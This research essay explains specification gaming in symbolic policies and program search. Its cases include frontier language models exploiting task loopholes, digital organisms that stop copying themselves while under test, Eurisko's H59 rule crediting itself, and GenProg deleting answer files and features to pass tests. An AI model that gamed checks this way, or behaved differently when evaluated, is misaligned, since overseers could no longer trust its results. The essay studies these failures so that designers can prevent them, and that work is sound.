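# Specification gaming when policies are symbolic programs

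## What are symbolic policies, and what does it mean to game a specification?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what its designer intended. Researchers have documented it mostly in artificial agents that run on neural networks, whose decision rules are large tables of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A symbolic policy is a decision rule written in a readable form, such as a short program, a decision tree, a state machine or a set of logic rules. People can go through such a policy line by line, edit it, and sometimes prove things about it. Gaming can still be hard to catch, however clear the program is, because the fault may lie in the objective, the sensors that feed it or the assumptions behind it.

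### Rewards, policies and a cleaning robot

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that picks the action, given the state or the history so far. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γ^t r_t]. The return is the sum of the rewards r_t, with a discount factor γ (at most 1) that makes later rewards count for less.

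For example, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) places a cleaning robot in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The state records each cell's contents, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt. The robot's six actions are four moves, "vacuum", which picks up dirt or drops it at the bin, and "cover", which puts a rug over the dirt. Training optimises a proxy reward, the number of cells that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty. The sensor does not detect dirt under a rug, so covered cells count as clean. The true reward, which represents what the designer wants, is the number of patches of dirt that reach the bin.

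Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran both on 20 random layouts. An "exploiter" covered any dirt it stood on, and an "honest" policy carried dirt to the bin. The exploiter finished with a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the honest policy finished with 23.9 and 3.6. Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy, with some extra reward for approaching dirt and the bin. It covered two patches of dirt, delivered none, and ended with a proxy reward of 23.

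In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) give the standard definition of the term: behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In their best-known example, an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to a brilliant unexpected move in Go, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. This matters a good deal for readable policies, because a strange line in a program does not by itself show whether the policy is gaming the specification or has found an ingenious solution.

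When the objective is a reward, people often call specification gaming "reward hacking", though some researchers use that term only for what happens during training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. They gave large language models eight tasks, each with a loophole. Every frontier model they tested exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of the tasks. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited loopholes 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

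### Four ways to write a policy down

Osei's exploiter is already a symbolic policy. As a decision tree, with a rule for moving added to make it complete, it has one question and two leaves:

```
Is there dirt in this cell?
   yes -> cover
   no  -> move towards the nearest uncovered dirt
```

Anyone who knows what the robot is for can see the problem in the second line. Real training runs usually produce bigger trees. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) obtained a three-node tree that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, a 769-node tree that plays the Atari game Pong perfectly, and a 9,757-node tree for a simulated running robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always compute which conditions led to an action in the larger trees, but no person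 can do this unaided. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) make the same complaint and propose pruning such trees after training.

A program needs a policy language, a restricted programming language that fixes which sensors the program may read, which actions it may take and how it may combine them. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, print a policy that their search found for the accelerator of a simulated racing car. In simplified notation:

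```
if   -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line, RPM is the engine speed, and the sum runs over the last five readings. So the program targets a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It uses two of the 29 available sensors. An engineer could say what each term does, but would find it harder to explain why the constant is 48.79 and not 40. Languages with loops and named conditions look more like everyday code. In Karel, a gridworld where an agent moves around and handles markers, a complete policy can be as short as "if a marker is present, pick it up and move".

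State machines add memory. They consist of modes, each with its own action, and of conditions for switching between them. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, give an example, after earlier work by Inala and colleagues, in which a car has to leave a parking space between two others. Somewhat simplified:

```
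mode 1: forward, steer left      front gap <= 0.30        -> mode 2
mode 2: backward, steer right    rear gap small           -> mode 1
                                 clear of the car ahead   -> mode 3
mode 3: straighten the car       car straight             -> stop
```

Logic rules, finally, state the conditions under which an action is right. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, train policies made of weighted rules such as this one, from a game in which the agent must fetch a key:

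```
right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key),
                not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).
```

The agent should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. The game provides only its raw state, so a separate perception module turns that state into the facts this rule uses, each with a probability. For example, a classifier uses the distance between two objects to determine whether they count as "close by".

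Trees are the most common of these forms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers the literature up to 2024, lists 27 works on decision-tree policies, 14 on rules, 14 on graphs (the group that includes state machines) and eight on programs.

### Search, distillation and synthesis

Of the 27 works on trees in that survey, 17 fit a tree to imitate an opaque policy trained beforehand, and the other 10 learn the tree directly. A program's origin matters for gaming because it determines what the program copies.

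*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents LEAPS, a method that searches for a program using only the reward as information about the task. LEAPS first generates 50,000 random Karel programs, without reference to any task, and uses most of them to train a network that encodes each program as a vector and decodes vectors back into programs. The training pulls programs that behave alike towards nearby vectors. For a new task, the search samples a batch of vectors, decodes them, runs the resulting programs, and shifts its sampling towards those that scored highest. It repeats this until the reward stops rising or it reaches a set limit. The method solved two of six Karel tasks completely and scored 0.18 out of 1 on one that involves collecting markers around a house. Because the search relies only on the reward,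 it does not favor a program that delivers dirt over one that covers it if both score equally. The program that covers dirt is also shorter, so it is probably easier to find.

Distillation starts from a neural network. The space of programs is jagged, since one changed symbol can ruin a policy, and the reward gives poor guidance through it. Verma and colleagues, whose framework goes by the acronym PIRL, therefore train a network first and use it as an "oracle". The designer supplies a sketch, a template that limits the shape of the program, and the search looks within it for the program e that stays closest to the network e_N. Distance here means

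d(e_N, e) = Σ_h ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

a sum over a set of driving histories h. Because a half-finished program gets the car into situations that the network would never meet, the search keeps running the current program, asks the network what it would have done there, and adds the answers to the set. It stops when the program's reward no longer improves. On the easier of two tracks the resulting program took 61.6 seconds a lap against the network's 54.3. Without the oracle, the search needed more than two minutes a lap on that track and found nothing that could finish the harder one within twelve hours.

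VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. To focus the tree on states where mistakes matter most, it samples training states in proportion to V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s,a), the gap between the return the network expects from state s and the return after the worst action there. In Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, where unweighted imitation needed 7,967. For ReLU networks, a common type, imitation is unnecessary. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) translates the trained network directly into a tree-shaped program. With either method, the program inherits the network's objective, so if the network learned to game its specification, a faithful copy will do the same in readable form.

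Synthesis from a formula does without a reward. The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events, and a tool constructs a controller that meets it. Suppose the cleaning robot also has a charging dock:

```
always (pickup -> eventually deliver)
and ((not dock) until clean)
```

The formula is true or false of an endless sequence of time steps. "Always p" means that p holds at every step, and "eventually p" means that it holds now or at some later step. "p until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it, so the formula fails if q never comes. The other two operators can be defined from "until", since "eventually q" is shorthand for "true until q" and "always p" is shorthand for "not eventually not p". Logicians write the example as G(pickup → F deliver) ∧ (¬dock U clean), which means that whenever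 the robot picks up dirt it later delivers it, and that it stays off its dock until the room is clean. If "clean" means what the cheap sensor reads, a robot that covers all four patches and never picks anything up satisfies both parts of the formula.

This construction is called reactive synthesis, and the literature treats it as a game against the environment. The system wins if it has a strategy that satisfies the formula for every possible sequence of inputs (*TempoBench*, 2025). Current tools such as *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) output the winning strategy as a state machine or a circuit.

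### Where intent can get lost

Between what a designer wants and what a program does there are up to four translations, and intent can go missing in each.

The Lego example illustrates the step from intent to specification. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, and that it is easy to miss one such condition. Repairs can miss conditions too. Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode still carrying dirt, and mixed demonstrations of honest behaviour into the training. The retrained network covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. But it still incurred one unit of penalty in Osei's accounting, which can only be for a patch that it picked up and never delivered. A designer also has to find the loophole before writing such a penalty.

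Formulas, logic rules and reward machines (finite-state machines that read named events and output reward) also depend on a labelling function, which determines which named events, such as "deliver" or "clean", are true in each raw state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats labelling functions as unavoidably noisy, and Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, likewise takes noise to be inherent in real-world ones. Random noise may be a milder problem than errors the agent can cause, such as the dirt sensor's error under a rug, because the agent can exploit those.

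A designer can also state the right goal but introduce a fault when turning the specification into a training signal. Success in most tasks is rare at first, so designers add shaping rewards for progress. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, which Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the goal was to finish the race quickly and the shaping reward was for hitting green blocks on the course. The best policy became to circle forever, hitting the same blocks. Designers can prevent this by giving the extra reward for going from state s to s′ the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is a function that scores states. The discounted extras along any path then cancel except for the first and last terms, so circling earns nothing. Osei used shaping of this form. Krakovna and colleagues count shaping as part of the specification in a broad sense, but separating the two makes the fault easier to trace. Synthesis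 produces controllers without turning the specification into a training signal.

The last step is from training signal to program, and training may end with the wrong program even when everything before it was right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learned to pursue the wrong goal despite a correct specification. The learned goal coincided with the intended one in training but diverged from it in new situations. Distillation can also introduce faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays a simplified one-player Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, which scored perfectly in testing. A theorem prover then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, but it was not known whether it had others.

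The program's readability helps directly only with this last step. Someone who reads the Pong tree can work out what the paddle will do and compare that with what the training signal rewarded. But reading a rule about "clean" does not show when the detector reports "clean", and reading a controller does not show which requirement its designer forgot to write. Readability can help indirectly when a reader who knows the intent compares the program with it and skips the steps between, as with the word "cover" in the exploiter's tree. Proponents of the two main positions disagree about how often this works outside toy examples.

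### Two answers

One position is that readable policies put people back in control, because people can read, edit and verify them. The Pong tree is good evidence for this. Once Bastani and colleagues had the counterexample, they found the region where the tree chose badly and added one node at the top to override its choice there. The prover then took under five seconds to confirm that the repaired tree never loses. Checks on neural networks were much slower. For a related property in Atari Pong, checking a tree took under three seconds per test point, while the network verifier used for comparison took between 12 and 649 seconds on four points and ran for an hour on a fifth without an answer. Verification has advanced since 2018, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still call the lack of rigorous guarantees for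 neural policies a major barrier to deployment.

Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to improve LEAPS programs by editing them on three Karel tasks. Three edits raised the mean reward by 97.1% and five edits by 125%. They also argue that readable programs let people diagnose problems before anything runs. I put less weight on this experiment than on the proof because it measured reward. It shows that people can improve a program's score on its specification, but not whether they would notice that the specification was wrong. Newer work also offers little evidence from human readers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) argues that users of a programmatic scheduling policy can trace which branch produced a decision, but leaves studies with people to future work.

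The other position is that the program correctly follows a faulty specification. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to misspecification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve. Their argument applies to both networks and programs. Proving that a program meets its specification does not remove the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes safety guarantees based on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier, so a mistake in the model or the specification carries over into the guarantee.

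Some of the generalization that people have credited to the readable form of programs also seems to come from the reward. Verma and colleagues reported that their racing programs could drive on unfamiliar tracks where the neural networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this was because the programs drove more slowly, so they retrained the networks with half the weight on forward speed. Many of the new networks failed to learn their training track, but between 69% and 100% of those that learned it could also finish the unfamiliar ones.

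The cart-pole experiment of Bastani and colleagues supports both sides. Their tree earned the maximum reward of 200, as did the network it was trained from, but neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling back to the upright position. The reward only required that the pole not fall below a certain height. They discovered the instability by trying to prove stability, which is practical for a small tree and very hard for a network. But they first had to think of stability and write it down as a separate requirement, and they fixed the problem by training a new tree from a classical controller with a stability guarantee, not by editing the original tree.

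## What did program search exploit before language models wrote code?

The cart-pole tree earned full reward but failed a requirement that nobody had written down. Similar faults have long appeared in program search, where a computer generates programs, runs them and keeps the ones that score best. Systems such as AlphaEvolve now use language models to propose the programs, but earlier ones used random changes or hand-written rules. Most of the cases below come from genetic programming, which mutates programs and builds each new generation from the highest scorers. People could in principle read all of these programs, so the cases also give some evidence of how often people find exploits by reading the code.

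### Atari programs that hardly use the screen

Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, evolved programs that take in the pixels of a game and choose a joystick action. Each program is a row of 40 nodes. A node applies a function f to the outputs of up to two other nodes, or to the screen itself, and multiplies the result by a constant:

out = p · f(x, y)

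Four numbers describe each node. Two specify its inputs x and y, one specifies its function f from a list of about 50, and one sets the constant p between −1 and 1. The functions cover arithmetic, comparisons, statistics such as the mean, and ways of cutting up or rearranging a list. The program receives the screen as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Each action the game allows has an output linked to a node, and on each frame the program takes the action with the highest output. Many nodes connect to no output, so someone reading the program can ignore them.

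The search starts from one random program. In each generation it makes nine mutated copies, plays the game with each, and replaces the parent with a copy that scores at least as well. It compares programs only by their score for the whole game, and it stops after 10,000 evaluations.

In the fighting game Kung-Fu Master, the evolved programs averaged 57,400 points over five runs of the search. A professional human tester scored 22,736, and the best deep-learning agent in the comparison scored 40,835. The program that Wilson and colleagues describe mostly repeats a crouching punch, with some sideways movement in between. It usually selects the punch using just the average pixel value in one colour layer. Crouching exposes the fighter to fewer attacks, the punch is enough to defeat the enemies, and the sideways steps avoid some blows.

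An early program for the shooting game Centipede is even simpler. Without using any information from the screen, it always outputs "down, left and fire", which moves the player into the bottom left corner, where few enemies come, and fires continuously. The experiment randomly repeated the previous action on a quarter of frames, which could disrupt a program that relied on exact timing but doesn't affect one that always takes the same action. Programs from later in the search dodge approaching enemies, but most then return to the basic strategy. The final programs averaged 24,708 points, about twice the human tester's score and five times that of the best deep-learning agent.

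Neural networks can also evolve blind strategies. Networks evolved by other researchers scored almost the same in Centipede, 25,275. In that earlier work, controllers that received random noise instead of the screen outscored all the others in 7 of 61 games. Wilson and colleagues think that evolved players resemble each other because the search selects them by their results over entire games. An action survives if it works well on average, even if it is wrong in many situations.

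The program for Boxing does respond to the screen. It advances on its opponent with a series of jabs and pins it against the ropes. Its graph is also more complex than the other two, so the easiest programs to read may just be the simplest ones. Readability also helps only if someone reads the program. In the game Defender, the evolved programs averaged 993,010 points, more than four times as many as the next best agent, and the paper does not explain how. We cannot tell from the score alone whether they found a very good strategy or a fault in the game's scoring.

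### An exploit or a good strategy?

Whether the crouching punch is specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal is to win at Kung-Fu Master, the punch is good play. It doesn't rely on a bug, and one of the paper's authors tried it by hand, scored better than when playing normally, and now uses no other attack. Yet Wilson and colleagues find the simplicity of such programs "disconcerting", because the programs do not seem to have learned about the game. Researchers use Atari games partly to test whether an agent can turn raw images into sensible decisions. The Centipede program ignores the images, so its score is no evidence of that ability, and by this standard it does game the benchmark.

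Reading the program does not resolve this. "Crouch and punch" is as easy to understand as "cover" was in the cleaning robot's tree, but the reader would also have to know whether the designer wanted points, varied play or proof of visual skill.

One practical test for specification gaming is whether the designer, after learning how the program works, wants to change the specification. Wilson and colleagues propose changes, such as rewarding novelty or counting the reward from only certain frames, but mainly because simple strategies can trap the search before it reaches better ones. Another kind of evolved program averaged 34,732 points in Centipede, which supports their explanation. To that extent, the corner strategy is just a mediocre solution, which the designer could reject without changing the objective.

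### Eurisko's fleets and its self-crediting rule

The same ambiguity arose in a 1981 war-game tournament. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Lenat had it design a spaceship fleet for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game with more than a hundred pages of rules on costs and trade-offs. Eurisko simulated battles between candidate fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

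Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the tournament, partly by exploiting gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit removed only one person and left enough crew to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. In a losing battle, the rules allowed that ship to hold the front line alone while the others withdrew, repaired themselves and started again.

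The organisers banned repairs and made other changes for 1982. Eurisko won again, this time mainly with fast ships that had no armour, and the organisers planned further changes for 1983.

People had read these rules before the tournament. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleted heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the win. The loopholes did not bother him because he wanted to win a tournament, not to learn about real warfare. The organisers, who were trying to simulate fleet combat, were less pleased. So a person reading a program will catch an exploit only if they care about the purpose it defeats.

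Another of Eurisko's discoveries was clearly an exploit. Each heuristic was a record with named slots, and by then the code in a slot averaged about three lines. Eurisko also gave each record a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat examined it but could not at first understand what was so good about it. He then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

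Lenat had designed the language H59 was written in, and he was examining the rule because its score was so high, but he still had to watch it run to see what it was doing. An instruction that adds a name to a list probably looks harmless to someone who doesn't know which other parts of the system use that list to assign worth. The exploit was also hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach.

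### Programs that behaved differently under test

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and designs. They chose surprising anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how common exploits are. But the contributors report that the most common surprise in the field is probably finding that they selected for something other than what they intended.

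One anecdote concerns digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks run faster and therefore copy themselves faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without improvements in copying speed complicating the results. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

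Copying rates stayed level at first and then rose, which should have been impossible. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, so it registered no improvement.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates continued to improve because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This left no separate test for organisms to recognise.

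In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once. Feldt found no bug in the search, so he checked the simulator. The programs were creating a braking force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. This earned a perfect score because zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. A reader who knew about brakes might have noticed the enormous force in the program, but would also have needed to know how the simulator stored numbers to see why the program scored well.

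A suspected exploit sometimes turns out to be a valid solution. Babak Hodjat tested a system that evolves sets of rules on a multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which of several input signals to forward. The system returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected an exploit and ran the rules on every possible input, expecting to find a bug in the scoring, but every answer was right. They then examined the code closely and found that the solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated rules, so some conditions did not need to be written out. They could test every input only because the problem had a limited number of them.

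Lehman and colleagues also count a less clear-cut case as valid. An organism had to follow a trail of nutrients, was penalized for stepping off it, and could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected the best solution to overshoot by one step, but one organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. That is ingenious if the aim is to master this particular trail. But a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length, so a designer who wanted a general trail follower might well call it gaming.

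Evolved programs can also become hard to read. In early genetic programming, they grew with each generation and filled up with code that had no effect on their behaviour. This "bloat" has an evolutionary advantage because a random mutation is less likely to hit something important in a program that is mostly junk, so the program's offspring are more likely to work. Wilson and colleagues avoided unlimited growth by fixing the number of nodes in advance. A search for high scores does not favour readable programs unless the designer builds in that preference.

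### Repairs that removed the feature

Automated program repair provides the best counts of such exploits. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the repair system GenProg in 2009. It mutates a faulty program, favouring versions that pass more test cases, until it finds one that passes them all. The tests take the place of a formal specification.

Lehman and colleagues report three ways in which GenProg satisfied tests without repairing anything:

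- A sorting program sometimes failed to sort, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made it return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.
- Another set of tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to that candidate and to all the others. The researchers noticed the sudden run of perfect scores, inspected the programs and saw that they were still broken.
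- To prevent endless computation, a third project limited the processor time that a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

In each case, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour. These are anecdotes, but Qi, Long and colleagues later checked GenProg's published results systematically in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi's team reran the patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones, and did the same for RSRepair, which searches at random, and a third system called AE. They call a patch "plausible" if it gives the right output on every test input, and "correct" if it repairs the defect.

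| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches analysed | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible and equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed two of the 105 defects. Most of its other patches failed the tests when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly. The original experiments had not checked the results adequately. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual sign of success, and did not check the image. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output.

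The tests for the programming language PHP had a more intricate fault. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the patched version of PHP it was testing. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, and GenProg's test harness counted certain crashes as success. The harness accepted 167 bad patches this way. These and the bad patches for libtiff make up all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches. As with H59 and the deleted answer files, the program being tested could affect its own evaluation.

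The plausible patches had a different problem. Typically, the defect lay in a feature that only the failing test exercised, so GenProg could pass that test without affecting the others by removing the feature or making the program return before reaching it. For example, libtiff contained a faulty check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its allotted memory. The patches removed the check and so reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Deletion is sometimes the right repair, however. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects and plausible ones for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg.

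Better tests stopped the exploits but did not lead to correct repairs. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It found 13 new patches, all plausible but wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch. A later system could construct one for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could do so for only three of those 20. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed just one test and a patch earned no partial credit for getting closer to passing it.

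GenProg's patches were ordinary, readable source code, and people had read some of them. An earlier study had found that developers could maintain code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches just delete something. They also found no indication that any of the developers in that study had thought the patches were wrong. The study tested maintenance, so the developers might have caught the errors if asked to look for them. But it does show that people can work easily with readable code without discovering that it fails at its purpose.

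Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who include GenProg's original developers, argue in their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that many of GenProg's design decisions mattered less than its role as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful patches for real bugs. This is compatible with the criticism, since a handful of correct patches is enough for an existence proof, though not for a user to decide whether to trust the next patch.

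In these cases, researchers were more often alerted by a suspicious score than by reading the code. H59's worth, the organisms' copying rates, the perfect marks after the answer files were deleted, and Feldt's instant success all looked too good. Reading the code helped mainly after researchers knew there was something to explain.

| Case | What the program exploited | How people found it | Fix |
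|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master and Centipede (arguably good play) | Simple actions with a high average score | Reading the graph and watching its values during play | None; the authors proposed rewarding novelty |
| Eurisko's fleets | Gaps in the war game's rules | Lenat's reviews; the organisers saw the fleet win | New rules, in which Eurisko found new gaps |
| Eurisko's H59 | Credit for other heuristics' discoveries | Watching it run, after reading had failed | Protected code that rules could not change |
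| Digital organisms | Fixed inputs in the test, then chance | Copying rates rose when they should not have | Comparison with ancestors in the normal environment |
| Aircraft brakes | Number overflow in the simulator | Near-perfect scores came too early | Not reported |
| GenProg: empty list, endless sleep | Incomplete tests and limits | Not reported | Changes to the scoring or bans on the behaviour |
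| GenProg: deleted answer files | Access to the files used for scoring | Sudden perfect scores, then inspection | Changes to the scoring or bans on the behaviour |
| GenProg: 304 implausible patches | Checks of exit codes, not outputs | Independent rerun of the tests | Corrected test scripts |
| GenProg: 104 deletions among 110 plausible patches | Features that few tests covered | Reading the patches and writing new tests | More tests, after which GenProg found no patches |

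## Does a smaller policy language leave less room for gaming?

Most of the fixes in those cases changed the scoring. A designer can also change the policy language. If the cleaning robot had no "cover" instruction, no program could hide dirt under a rug, even if the sensor would have missed it there. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when restricting the available policies can make a faulty reward safe to optimise.

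### When is a proxy hackable?

Their definition always refers to a particular set of policies Π. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy reward is hackable over Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no change does this, the proxy is unhackable. The definition does not depend on whether training would make the harmful change, because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about the path that training takes.

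They give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where the true reward is one point per room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because losing the point for the kitchen can at most cancel the gain from a counted room. But a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 while lowering the true return from 2 to 1.

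The choice of policy language matters because it determines Π. Suppose a robot should take parcels to a bin, and the proxy pays one point each time it picks up a parcel. Consider three programs:

```
deliver:  repeat { go to parcel; pick up; go to bin; put in bin }
loop:     repeat { pick up; put down }
idle:     wait
```

In the time available, "deliver" takes ten parcels to the bin. "Loop" picks up a parcel and puts it straight down again 14 times, and two parcels happen to land in the bin.

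| Program | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| deliver | 10 | 10 |
| loop | 2 | 14 |
| idle | 0 | 0 |

If the language has no "put down" instruction, it cannot express "loop". The two rewards then rank the remaining programs the same way, so the search can safely maximise the proxy. Adding the instruction makes the proxy hackable even though the reward function hasn't changed, because switching from "deliver" to "loop" gains four points of proxy return and loses eight points of true return.

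Unlike a penalty, leaving an instruction out of the policy language rules out every program that needs it, including exploits nobody has imagined.

### Why random choices matter

Skalse and colleagues' main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random with any probabilities. Over this set, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A useful but imperfect proxy is therefore hackable over this set.

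The reason is that return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F^π(s,a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F^π(s,a),

where the rewards R(s,a) are the weights. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and together the points fill a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the return rises steadily in that direction.

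Let u be the direction of the proxy and v the direction of the true reward, both scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. Starting from a policy inside the shape, take a small step in the direction u − v. Per unit of that step, the returns change in proportion to

u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ for the proxy, and
v · (u − v) = cos θ − 1 for the true reward.

Unless θ is zero, the first number is positive and the second is negative. The step is always possible because a point inside the shape has other policies on every side. The two exceptions arise because the two rewards rank policies identically when θ is zero, and because a constant reward has no direction.

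The argument applies to any set of policies with some volume, so several natural restrictions do not help. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for the set of all policies with close to the best possible return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

A finite set of policies consists of isolated points and has no volume, so a small change to one policy usually produces a policy outside the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is an imperfect proxy that is unhackable and not constant. To find one, they gradually change the true reward towards another reward that would reverse the order of two policies. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first tie treats some policies as equal that the true reward ranks differently,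 but it reverses no rankings. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so this result applies to them.

However, it guarantees only that a safe imperfect proxy exists, and the designer may be using a different one. The parcel robot's proxy, for example, is hackable over a set of just three programs.

A variation on that example shows the difference between the two results. If the designer lowers the proxy reward for "loop" from 14 points to 9, both rewards rank the three programs in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable. Suppose the language then gains an instruction that lets a program flip a coin at the start and run either "deliver" or "idle". This program has an expected return of 5 on both rewards. Switching from it to "loop" raises the proxy return to 9 but lowers the true return to 2, so the proxy is hackable again.

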